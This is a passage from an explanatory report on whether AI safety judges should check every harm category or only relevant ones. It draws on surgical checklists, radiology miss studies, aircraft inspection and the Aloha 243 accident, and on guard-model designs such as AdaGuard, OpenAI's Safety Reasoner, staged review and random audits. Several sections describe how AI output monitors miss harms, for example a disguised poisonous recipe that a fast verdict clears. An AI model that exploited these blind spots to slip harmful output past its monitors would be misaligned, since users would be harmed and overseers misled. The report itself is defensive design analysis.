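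The earlier study had no comparison hospitals, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from that of other improvements made in the same months. Haynes and colleagues also told each hospital about weaknesses they had found there before it adopted the list. Their figures suggest that the listed precautions do not explain the whole drop in complications. They tracked six precautions, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose by 22.5 percentage points. If only those extra patients had benefited, their complication rate would have had to fall by about 18 points (4.0 ÷ 0.225) to lower the overall rate by 4, but the average rate was only 11 percent to begin with. Some patients may have gained from receiving five precautions instead of three, but better teamwork or unrelated changes probably helped too.

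Later results vary widely. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes an American program after which infections from bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent while overall deaths hardly changed. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths fell 62 percent at a Brazilian heart hospital. It also cites an Italian study in which deaths within 90 days fell 27 percent but deaths within 30 days did not fall. Many of these studies have the same weakness as the first one. None of the 13 studies in another review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, assigned patients or hospitals to the checklist at random.

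Even if the surgical checklist had a large and certain benefit, we would learn little from it about whether AI judges should check irrelevant harm categories. Nearly every item on the checklist applies to nearly every operation, while most harm categories are irrelevant to most outputs.

### Ticking without checking

The Ontario result led to a dispute about whether surgical teams had used the list. Almost all of the province's large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 percent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarizes doubts about those reports from Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial accompanying the study. If Leape was right, the study measured the effect of a government making hospitals fill in a form, which may be very different from the effect of a team stopping to check.

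There are good reasons to share his doubts. In the eight-hospital study, only 56.7 percent of patients received all six precautions after the hospitals adopted the checklist, even though the hospitals had volunteered and researchers were collecting data. The Ontario hospitals' near-perfect figures come from early 2013, more than two years after the last hospital adopted the checklist, so they don't show what teams were doing during the study.

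But unless someone was there to watch, anyone who believes in checklists can explain away a disappointing result by saying that people only ticked the boxes. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 also did more than hand out a form; they ran a training program or something similar. And if busy teams commonly tick boxes without checking, a hospital should count that among the effects of requiring a checklist.

An AI judge can also tick off a list without doing the checks. Li and colleagues found that DynaGuard usually still returned "unsafe" after they deleted the rule that the content violated, so a verdict may depend very little on the policy it is meant to apply. If a judge returns "no violation" for each of twenty categories, a company should therefore not take this as proof that it compared the text with each policy.

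### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors often miss a disease because they never consider it. Some diagnostic checklists are general reminders to pause and think of alternatives. Others list the diseases that could cause a specific complaint.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, compared the two kinds of checklist in a randomized experiment. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group had no help, and another had a general prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. A third had the same prompt and a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned these students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

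| Help | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| General prompt | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the correct diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The specific list helped a lot when it included the right answer. The general prompt made no significant difference, and the slightly lower accuracy with an incomplete list could be due to chance. More worryingly, students with an incomplete list were significantly more confident than students with no help, although they were no more accurate and knew that the list might be incomplete.

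These results fit the formula for selective review, in which overall sensitivity depends on how often the selector includes the right category. If a list contains the correct diagnosis with probability *q*, the expected accuracy is

0.75*q* + 0.43(1 − *q*).

This exceeds the 49 percent accuracy of students without help if *q* is above about 19 percent, and the 53 percent accuracy of students with the general prompt if *q* is above about 31 percent. Even a fairly poor list can therefore improve average accuracy. But patients whose disease is missing from the list don't benefit, and their doctor may be more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

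The experiment is good evidence for naming the possibilities, but it doesn't show that a short list of relevant possibilities is better than a complete one. It didn't test a complete list, since the general prompt names no diseases and nobody could give a doctor a list of every disease. The general prompt is more like asking a judge whether a reply contains anything harmful, which also worked poorly in Fox and colleagues' study of omissions in medical notes.

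A patient's symptoms are also a much better guide to the disease than a request's topic is to the harm in an AI's response. The disease causes the symptoms, so a symptom such as shortness of breath rules out many other diseases. A request for low-sodium dinners doesn't cause the assistant to suggest a poison. Checking only the relevant categories should therefore work better in an emergency department than in a review of AI outputs.

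Other studies of diagnostic lists have had mixed results. Kämmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a specific list helped only with difficult cases. They also say that research, including a study by Sibbald and colleagues on reading heart tracings, suggests that specific knowledge helps more than general advice about avoiding bias. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes two Canadian studies in which checklists improved diagnosis in cardiology, and another study in which a checklist of symptoms made no difference. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainee oral surgeons, those who used lists of possible diagnoses made about as many mistakes as those who didn't.

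A longer list of possibilities could also lead doctors to order unnecessary tests, much as extra harm categories lead to false flags. This didn't happen in Berlin, where students with lists ordered no more tests than the others. But every group ordered an average of at least 22 of the 30 available tests, so there was little room for an increase. The students were also diagnosing textbook cases of a single complaint, and the benefit of a list might be larger or smaller for experienced doctors with unusual patients.

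### The gorilla and the breast mass

In the best-known experiment on what radiologists overlook, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules, which are small growths, in lung scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else.

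*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews later versions of the gorilla experiment. When chiropractic students viewed X-rays containing gorillas of varying contrast, between 10 and 20 percent noticed each one. In an online survey, 34 of 699 anesthesiologists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. They were asked only whether they had any comments on the case, so those who saw something odd but didn't mention it were counted as having missed it.

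Overlooking a gorilla in a scan harms no patient, so Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, used a scan that showed a breast mass 9.1 centimeters across, swollen lymph nodes and lung nodules. They asked 50 radiologists to mark the nodules in a series of scans, ending with this one, and then asked what else they had noticed. Another 30 viewed the same scan with a list of five abnormalities and ticked the ones they saw.

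| | Searched for lung nodules (50 radiologists) | Used the list (30 radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the breast mass | 66% | 3% |
| Missed the swollen lymph nodes | 30% | 10% |

This is the strongest medical evidence for checking a full list. Years of experience made no detectable difference to who missed the mass, so hiring more experienced radiologists would probably not have solved the problem. The 66 percent miss rate may be too low. Of the 17 radiologists who said the scan showed breast cancer, two had just answered that they noticed no other medically relevant finding. They may have changed their answer because the question mentioned cancer.

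The comparison has several weaknesses. Williams and colleagues didn't randomly assign radiologists to the two tasks, and the group with the list worked online and viewed only two scans. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 66 versus 3 percent, but the result comes from a single scan. The list was also much shorter than a typical list of harm categories. And 14 of the 30 radiologists who used it ticked pneumonia, which wasn't one of the abnormalities the researchers had chosen the scan for. If the patient didn't have pneumonia, the list led to many false flags as well as nearly perfect detection of the mass.

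Hults and colleagues describe a study with a similar result, which used brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found none in an average of 4.5 patients. A routine reading isn't restricted to one kind of abnormality, so the benefit seems to have come from telling the radiologists what to look for.

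But a narrow task doesn't always make doctors overlook other things. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, doctors viewed abdominal scans after learning that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the organ being donated more thoroughly, but their detection rates for the two organs did not differ significantly. Overall, they found only 44 percent of the abnormalities. The researchers had asked them to report anything of concern, which may have kept their search broad.

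Hults and colleagues also question whether some of these misses are inattentional blindness, since radiologists know they should watch for unexpected findings and may have been dividing their attention. The distinction matters to psychologists and may affect how hospitals train staff, but it matters less for choosing between a full list and a narrow task, because the cancer goes unreported either way.

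Narrowed attention could plausibly affect an AI judge too. A judge that receives only the food policies when it checks a meal planner's replies is in much the same position as a radiologist looking for nodules. A language model processes every word of the reply, but that may not be enough to catch other harms, since many of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

A radiologist who notices a breast mass will report it, whatever the purpose of the scan. Under selective review, however, an AI judge that has only the food policies may recognize a poison and still correctly return "no violation". An operator who wants the judge to report unexpected harms has to tell it to, for example by adding an umbrella category.

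### Why people miss rare targets

There is strong evidence that people search badly for items that almost never turn up, which would make a long checklist less useful. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

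The effect is hard to remove. Making people wait before they answer doesn't eliminate it, and using an eye tracker to show them which areas they missed doesn't reduce it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies and only one increased detection. That remedy gave people short bursts of trials in which targets were common and told them whether their answers were correct, but it also increased false alarms.

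Becker and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by scattering known targets among the ordinary trials. Their volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in only 10 percent of ordinary trials. With the known targets mixed in, people found more of the Ts in ordinary trials, and their false alarm rate stayed below 2.2 percent. But the benefit was limited to targets similar to the known ones. When people had to look for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often among the known targets. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily at shapes resembling that letter but did not inspect more of the display.

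Many countries require airports to use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners. If the laboratory result holds at airports, pictures of guns will do little to help screeners find explosives. Likewise, adding examples of hate speech to the queue of a company's human reviewers is unlikely to make them better at noticing poisonous recipes.

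People may miss rare targets partly because their minds wander when nothing happens. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each complete 1,420 searches, with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, the target's rarity explained little once they accounted for the answers. They conclude that rarity causes misses largely through mind wandering but probably also has some direct effect.

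Their evidence for a cause is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers randomly assigned people to rare or common targets, but they couldn't randomly assign mind-wandering. Some people may have realized they had answered carelessly and then said their minds had wandered. The finding still matters for AI judges because they have no reason to become bored. A model with fixed weights that judges each reply in a separate call has no memory of a long run of safe replies, so it processes the ten-thousandth as it did the first. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends AI as a second reader of mammograms partly because fatigue and distraction don't affect it. Boredom, like the fatigue of a HAZOP team, is therefore no reason to shorten an AI judge's list.

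Another explanation could apply to AI. People may demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see, and this is rational if they want to make as few mistakes as possible. If a share *p* of cases contain the target, someone minimizing errors should report it only when the evidence favors it by more than

(1 − *p*) / *p* to 1.

When half the cases contain a target, someone searching for targets needs only slightly favorable evidence to report one. If only 1 percent of cases do, the evidence must favor a target by more than 99 to 1, so the person will miss many real targets.

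A judge could learn the same caution in training. If only one training example in a hundred violates the policy on toxic substances, and the training penalizes misses and false flags equally, the judge can score well by almost never flagging that category. Its developers can correct this by including more violations or penalizing misses more heavily. None of these experiments tested AI judges, so it is still a guess that this caution makes them miss violations in rare categories, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on rare categories than on common ones in Dong and colleagues' test.

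The people who read a judge's flags are fully susceptible to the effect. In the earlier worked example, one flag in 22 (about 4.5 percent) was correct under selective review, and one in 76 (about 1.3 percent) under exhaustive review. The exhaustive rate is close to the 1 percent target rate at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 percent of targets. Reading a flagged reply differs from searching a picture, and the flag tells the reviewer which category to consider. But exhaustive review could make violations so rare in the queue that reviewers overlook some of the extra ones it catches, even if alert fatigue never leads them to dismiss a flag unread.

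## How does aircraft maintenance divide full and targeted inspection?

An airline can't take an aircraft apart after every flight, so its mechanics check certain parts closely for particular faults and look over the rest more quickly. US rules also require a second person to inspect any work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. Researchers have measured how many faults airline inspectors find.

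### Specific tasks and zonal inspections

Manufacturers of large airliners commonly plan maintenance with a method called MSG-3 (Maintenance Steering Group 3). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the process in *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024). The manufacturer contributes knowledge of the design, airlines contribute experience operating and repairing aircraft, and regulators contribute knowledge of the rules. Together they produce a report that lists the minimum maintenance tasks and their intervals, and each airline bases its own program on that report.

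IMIBO's *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)* lists four parts of the analysis: systems and engines, structures, zones, and protection against lightning and strong radio fields. For systems and engines, planners identify the important items, work out how each could fail, and choose tasks for each cause of failure. HBK's *Creating Initial Scheduled Maintenance Plans for Aircraft* gives five types of task: servicing or lubricating a part, checking that it works, inspecting or measuring it, restoring it, and discarding it. This part of the program is selective because planners choose tasks only for the failures they have thought of.

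Zonal inspections are the exhaustive part of aircraft inspection. Planners divide the aircraft into zones, and an inspector looks over each one for anything wrong. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Zonal Analysis Procedure*, these inspections are meant to cover the areas that the others would miss. Under older FAA guidance, *AC 121-22B* (2010), inspectors examine "the entire visible contents of the zone" for obvious damage, loose parts, corrosion and leaks, normally with only a flashlight and a mirror. An AI judge does something similar when it applies an umbrella category such as "harm" to a whole reply.

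A zonal inspection can replace a specific task only if that task was a general visual inspection. Airbus (2024) lists such replacements in an appendix to its A320 maintenance report. Under the 2010 guidance, planners could not replace detailed inspections this way, or any task meant to prevent a failure that threatens safety. They also had to consider separate wiring inspections for any zone that might contain combustible material. Similarly, a company could sensibly let an umbrella harm category replace a few mild policies but keep separate policies for self-harm and poisons.

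A zonal inspection that replaces a dedicated check also has to happen often enough. *IAM 2025 Minutes of Meeting* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, identifies a gap in the current MSG-3 logic. Planners can drop a dedicated check of lightning protection because a zonal inspection would reveal the damage, without considering when the next one is due.

### What a general look finds

In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines technician working on a Boeing 727 noticed two cracks in the nearby skin, which turned out to be parts of a single 20-inch crack. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of a different accident, recounts the case. The FAA had ordered targeted inspections of that area six months earlier, but they would not apply to this aircraft for more than another year. The technician found the crack before the targeted program would have, but by chance rather than through a zonal inspection,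 and one such find can't show how often general inspection works.

The FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project* provides better evidence. For its *Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), Floyd Spencer, Colin Drury and colleagues asked 12 experienced inspectors from four airlines to examine a retired Boeing 737. Each inspector spent two days on ten job cards, the written instructions for an inspection. Most cards required a general inspection of an area and closer checks within it. The table shows the average share of faults an inspector found, calculated from the study's counts.

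| Faults | Average share found |
|---|---|
| 2 cracks at places identified on the cards | 63% |
| 13 other flaws, obvious once located | 72% |
| 49 less obvious cracks | 32% |
| 7 areas of major corrosion | 86% |
| 24 cracked tie-clips (small brackets), a mandatory check | 70% |
| 117 cracks at rivets in test panels | 46% |

The cards pointed to only 2 of the 64 flaws in the first three rows, so general inspection evidently finds many faults that specific instructions leave out. It also misses many, since even the best inspectors found only 34 of the 64 and the worst found 10. The true detection rate for less obvious cracks must be lower than 32 percent, because that list includes only cracks that at least one inspector found.

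Many of the cracks were smaller than the size that manufacturers and airlines count on inspectors to detect, so these figures don't mean that airliners are unsafe. The inspections were more thorough than an ordinary zonal look, and they were partly selective because the inspectors drew on experience. Eleven of the 12 inspectors found each of two matching cracks on opposite sides of the aircraft, and most described the area as a known trouble spot.

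Video of 11 inspectors working on the test panels showed that they noticed only 44 to 69 percent of the cracks. Most were much better at recognizing the cracks they noticed, and three recognized all of them. The two rates multiply, as they do for a selector and a judge, so an inspector who noticed 69 percent of the cracks and recognized 73 percent of the ones they noticed would catch about half. Better searching would therefore have helped all the inspectors, while teaching them what a crack looks like would have helped only a few.

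### Known faults and unread cards

Knowing where to look helped inspectors find the expected fault but could distract them from others. One inspector was so intent on finding an expected crack that he fetched a magnifying glass, and he missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above. All 12 inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported another visible crack about five inches away. Some may have seen it and decided that repairing the frame would fix it too, as one inspector said.

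An AI judge that stops at the first violation carries a similar risk if the company rewrites only the offending sentence, because any other violations still reach the user. They don't matter if the company blocks the whole reply.

Some inspectors searched in a fixed pattern, and a few went over an area once for cracks and again for corrosion, much like judging each harm category separately. Even these inspectors could lose their place after stopping to mark a fault. The researchers didn't measure whether systematic searchers found more faults.

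Some inspectors glanced at a card and put it aside, while others compared its drawings with the aircraft throughout the job. One finished so fast that an observer looked incredulous. He reread the card, realized he had done the detailed checks but skipped the general inspection, and went back and reported three more faults. Another card marked the exact spot of a crack, but only five inspectors found it, one of whom credited the drawing. Spencer and colleagues blame the misses partly on poor use of the card, though other aircraft parts also obscured the crack. Too few inspectors used the cards in each way for the study to measure the effect.

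The cards were part of the problem. One drawing showed the landing gear area from an angle that nobody could see on an assembled aircraft. Inspectors also disagreed about whether an area "from" one frame "to" another included those frames. Some searched beyond the boundary to be safe, but several said supervisors had questioned them for reporting faults outside their assigned area.

The order of the test panels affected how quickly inspectors worked. The first six inspectors started with a large panel that had few cracks, and worked slowly because they were unsure what they were looking for. They sped up after seeing their first large crack, so the researchers gave the other six the smaller panels first. The layout of inspection cards can also matter. The *Phase IV Progress Report* on human factors in aircraft maintenance found that cards on a portable computer worked better than paper ones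 in tests of eight inspection tasks.

### Required inspection items

At US airlines, a mechanic is responsible for every maintenance job, but only some jobs also need a separate inspection by a second person. The airline must list these jobs, including at least those that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. AviationPros' *Required Inspections and Work Turnover* gives adjusting the flight controls and installing a propeller as examples. The inspector must have the right training and authorization and, as the training firm Sassofia (2023) notes, can't be the person who did the work.

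The airline chooses these jobs by how bad a mistake would be, not by how likely it is. It also chooses them in advance, so the second inspector checks the work even if the mechanic reports that everything is fine. In staged review of AI outputs, by contrast, the second judge usually sees only the outputs the first one flags.

The benchmark figures give a rough idea of how much a second inspector adds. Thirteen of the 64 flaws on the aircraft were found by only one inspector. Averaged over every pair of inspectors, two would have found about 59 percent of the flaws, compared with 41 percent for one. Two would have found 65 percent if the flaws each inspector missed had been unrelated, so some flaws were evidently hard for everyone to find. Two AI judges built on similar models may miss even more of the same problems.

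### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept overboard and died, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed the aircraft on Maui.

The fuselage skin consisted of overlapping panels held together by glue and rivets. Where the glue failed, the rivets carried loads meant for the glue, and small cracks grew from neighboring rivet holes until they joined up. In 1987 Boeing had issued a bulletin on inspecting six pairs of these joints, but the FAA required inspection of only one pair, S-4. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had relied on statistics showing that S-4 was more likely to crack, and had considered how much work the inspections would take. Boeing's bulletin covered the joint that failed, S-10 left, but the FAA did not require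 its inspection.

This was selective review by likelihood, and it left out the joint that failed. But requiring inspection of every joint might not have saved the aircraft, because inspectors had also missed cracks in a joint they were required to check. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) explains that two Aloha inspectors had independently examined the right-hand S-4 joint in November 1987, and that staff had repaired it in two places. After the accident, investigators found visible cracks between the two repairs, and a laboratory found many more that an electrical test should have detected. Staff said they had done this test, but it wasn't in the maintenance records.

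The NTSB suggests several reasons for the failure. The inspectors had to look closely at about 1,300 rivets, sometimes at night and tied to the hangar rafters by ropes. After checking hundreds of sound rivets, people naturally stop expecting a crack and can miss one, much as laboratory volunteers overlook rare targets. Training was also poor. The inspector who did the first mandatory check on the aircraft couldn't explain what signs of corrosion to look for.

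Aloha's general inspections failed too. The airline had divided its most thorough inspection into 52 separate packages, which kept anyone from assessing the aircraft as a whole. Investigators later saw bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 in the fleet, and the NTSB concluded that staff had come to accept such signs as normal. A passenger boarding Flight 243 had noticed a crack in the fuselage but didn't tell the crew.

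### One look or many

An aircraft inspector who misses a crack usually gets another chance to find it. If each inspection had an independent 40 percent chance of finding a crack, three inspections would find it 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³), and a crack becomes easier to see as it grows. But the next inspection has to happen before the crack causes a failure. Aloha Airlines scheduled its major inspections by flight hours, but cracks grow because the fuselage is repeatedly pressurized. Its flights were short, so the fuselage went through about twice as many pressurizations in those hours as Boeing had assumed.

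A harmful reply may appear only once, and the user may act on it immediately. The meal planner's judge has one chance to catch the poisonous salt substitute, so a detection rate tolerable for a slow-growing crack could be far too low for the judge.

A fault in the AI system is more like a crack, because it can keep producing harmful replies until someone fixes it. If a faulty model gave 50 such replies and a judge had an independent 10 percent chance of catching each one, the judge would almost certainly catch at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 percent). That might be enough to reveal the fault, but about 45 harmful replies would already have reached users. Periodic broad checks are useful for finding faulty models, but they can't replace checking each reply where a single failure could be serious.

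Aircraft planners also know much more about what can go wrong than AI developers do. A part has a fixed place and a limited number of ways to fail, and airlines flying the same type of aircraft can pool decades of records. AI developers often change a model within months, so they have much less history to learn from. The FAA chose the wrong joints even with fleet statistics, so a company should be wary of dropping a severe harm category because it seems unlikely.

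The FAA had a better reason to shorten its list than a company using an AI judge has, because checking all six pairs of joints could have meant several times as many rivets for inspectors who were already tired and short of time. An AI judge doesn't get tired, so the company can't use fatigue to justify a short list.

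## How can a full check and a selective check be combined and tested?

A company can vary how closely it checks each category and output. It can give every category a quick verdict and reason only about the hard ones, or have a small classifier choose what a stronger judge reads. It can also check every output for severe harms and check for other harms only when they seem relevant, or review selectively and audit a random sample in full. All four arrangements take less computation than a close reading of every output against every policy, but they miss different harms.

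### A quick verdict on every category, with reasoning on the hard ones

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, present a guard model from the bank Capital One that decides for each policy whether to reason before giving a verdict:

1. The model receives a user's message and the operator's list of policies.
2. For each policy, it predicts whether the verdict will be easy or hard.
3. If it predicts an easy verdict, it answers "compliance" or "violation" at once.
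4. If it predicts a hard one, it first writes out what the policy covers and how it applies to the message.

AdaGuard is a form of exhaustive review because it gives a verdict on every policy and varies only the amount of reasoning. RePolicy, by contrast, requests only the policies that seem to apply.

The researchers trained the model to reason only when reasoning improves its verdict. Whenever the model chose to reason during reinforcement learning, they also had it judge the same policy without reasoning. The model earned the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong. Without this comparison, the model soon learned to reason about almost every policy.

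The table shows its average results on six test sets. The times are per message.

| Reasoning | F1 (out of 100) | Time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| On no policy | 89.3 | 2.6 s | 116 |
| On every policy | 89.7 | 11.6 s | 1,069 |
| On policies predicted to be hard | 90.3 | 7.5 s | 669 |

Adaptive reasoning scored slightly higher than reasoning about everything and took about a third less time. But compared with no reasoning, it took almost three times as long and raised F1 by only one point, so a company whose users want fast responses might reasonably do without it. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23 percent of the verdicts the model applied it to, but changed about 17 percent from right to wrong.

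In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained guard models on the same data with and without reasoning and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. AdaGuard's results fit that explanation, because reasoning made little difference on easy policies but raised F1 on hard ones by 7 to 9 points in earlier stages of training.

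This arrangement can miss a harm that looks easy to judge. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured difficulty by how often three models' verdicts agreed, so a disguised violation that all three confidently passed would count as easy. If the poisonous salt substitute looks like an ordinary ingredient, the judge may clear it without reasoning. Even on policies the researchers labeled hard, AdaGuard's F1 was only 63.5, compared with 90.0 on easy ones.

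A quick verdict can also bias the reasoning that follows it. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that gives a fast verdict, reasons, and then gives a final verdict. After ordinary training on examples, the reasoning could justify the fast verdict instead of checking the policy again. The developers therefore used a further stage of training that rewarded the final verdict and excluded the fast one. A company that builds a similar judge should check how often the final verdict differs from the first, and how often the change is right.

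The AdaGuard figures come from users' messages, not AI replies, and the test of unfamiliar policies used synthetic policies, so the figures don't show how well the model would judge the meal plan.

### A cheap classifier that decides what a stronger judge reads

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, the internal judge that applies detailed policies to content picked out by small classifiers, forms part of the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and use tools. OpenAI's system card for that product (2025) describes how the check for biological weapons works:

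1. A fast classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final reply, and decides whether each concerns biology.
2. If so, a reasoning model decides which part of a taxonomy of biological threats the content falls into, if any.
3. The system blocks content in the dangerous parts of the taxonomy.

The classifier found 96 percent of biology-related content in a test resembling ordinary traffic. About a quarter of the content it passed on was unrelated to biology, which wastes computation but blocks nobody. The reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test, and 64.7 percent of its flags were correct. Multiplying the two detection rates gives about 80 percent, which isn't a fair estimate of the whole system's detection rate because the difficult test included attacks that an earlier version of the reasoning model had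 missed, and the classifier may do worse on disguised content than on ordinary traffic.

The classifier reads the reply, so it can catch a biological danger in an answer to an innocent question, but it checks for no other kind of harm. A company that copied this design only for biology and self-harm might never send the poisonous recipe to its stronger judge.

The company can avoid this gap by having the first judge look for possible violations in every category rather than for topics. In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, exhaustive review caught 90 of the 100 violations and raised about 6,770 false flags. Suppose a second judge then checks the flagged outputs more closely, which means reading only about 7 percent of the total. If it keeps 95 percent of the true flags and clears 95 percent of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 339 false ones would remain. Roughly one flag in five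 would then be correct, compared with one in 76 before.

Staged review can beat selective review, which caught 72 violations with about 1,490 false flags, even if the second check is only moderately accurate. The second check must keep more than 80 percent of the first check's true flags and clear more than 78 percent of its false ones. It can't recover the ten violations that the first check missed.

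Some systems send the stronger judge the uncertain cases instead of the flagged ones. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a cheap classifier gives each text a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the text goes to a stronger judge if

|*s* − 0.5| < *δ*.

A wider margin *δ* sends more texts to the stronger judge, which costs more but misses fewer violations. The center of the range can also be moved. With a cutoff of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends on texts that score between 0.10 and 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 sends on every text that scores below 0.30. If the meal plan scored 0.02, the narrow margin would let it through, but the wide one would send it on. Any narrow margin has this weakness because it relies on the classifier's errors having borderline scores.

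*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, cites one system that cut the cost of judging by 70 to 80 percent with less than a 2 percent loss of accuracy. But a stronger judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the weaker one. In another test, combining Jev with a language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the better judge alone, even with ideal cutoffs, because the two tended to fail on the same texts. A company should therefore test the pair together and, if possible, use judges from different developers.

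Savings can also disappear when a company demands high reliability. In a third test in the survey, the fast judge did little better than chance, and under a strict standard at least 92 percent of cases went to the stronger one. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a chain of judges that starts with the weakest, and each judge sends the cases it can't settle to the next. With a target of 70 percent agreement, the chain settled 93 percent of cases, and the weakest judge handled more than half. Stricter targets sent more cases to the stronger judges and left more without a verdict, so a company also needs a rule for cases that no judge settles.

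A slower judge isn't always more accurate. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if the model finds something unsafe. That can work for a long conversation but is riskier for a single dangerous instruction that the user may follow immediately.

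### Severe categories always, milder ones by topic

A company can also sort its categories by severity:

1. List every category that applies to the product.
2. Mark those in which one missed harm would be very serious, and apply them to every output.
3. Apply each of the others only when the request or reply suggests it.

The threshold rule from the discussion of false alarms supports this approach, because a severe harm is worth checking for even when it is very unlikely.

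The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the same structure for a different purpose. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. To identify each model's large-scale risks, developers who follow the code list possible risks to areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, then analyze which ones the model poses. They must also include four specified risks, whatever that analysis finds.

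The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the code, gives the four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Some very serious risks are not on the code's fixed list, including major accidents, threats to privacy and the spread of child sexual abuse material. Developers consider these case by case. The code also calls for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, with broader or deeper assessment where the results warrant it, much like staged review.

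The code includes a sensible precaution that nobody can remove its four specified risks by arguing that they seem irrelevant to a particular model. But it governs how developers assess whole models, not which categories an AI judge should apply to a reply, and its chairs expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Its four risks would also be a poor fixed list for a meal planner.

To see the drawbacks of this arrangement, suppose that four of the 11 unlikely categories in the 100,000-output example are severe, and that the 20 violations outside the topical categories are split equally among all 11. The company checks for the three topical categories and the four severe ones. The last two columns of the table include the same second check as before.

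| Categories applied | Violations caught | False flags | Caught after second check | False flags after second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 topical | 72 | 1,490 | 68 | 75 |
| 3 topical and 4 severe | 79 | 3,440 | 75 | 172 |
| All 14 | 90 | 6,770 | 86 | 339 |

If the severe categories always stay on, the check still misses about 11 violations that the full list would catch, all in milder categories. With the second check, the full list catches about 17 more violations than the topical list and adds 264 false flags. That is about 15 false flags for each extra violation, compared with 293 without the second check. A company with a good second check therefore has much less reason to leave out even mild categories.

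This arrangement fails when the company misjudges the severity of a category. A meal-planning company might class "toxic substances" as mild because it is thinking of complaints about cleaning products. Someone who knows the product's users should rank the categories by the worst plausible outcome, not the typical one.

### Selective review with random full audits

A company can check most outputs against only the relevant harm categories and a random sample against the full list, which lets it measure what selective review misses. If these audits keep finding missed violations in a category, the company can apply that category more widely.

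The audit should pick outputs at random, because auditing only suspicious ones would miss many of the same harms the selector misses. Even with a random audit, most harmful replies that the selector misses still reach users. With a 1 percent audit, the poisonous meal plan has a 1 in 100 chance of a full check, and even then the user may have cooked the meal before the result arrives.

Audits are better at finding recurring faults than isolated ones. A faulty model would have to give about 300 harmful replies before an audit of 1 percent of replies had a 95 percent chance of including one. Auditing 10 percent reduces that to about 30, but someone must still read the results promptly.

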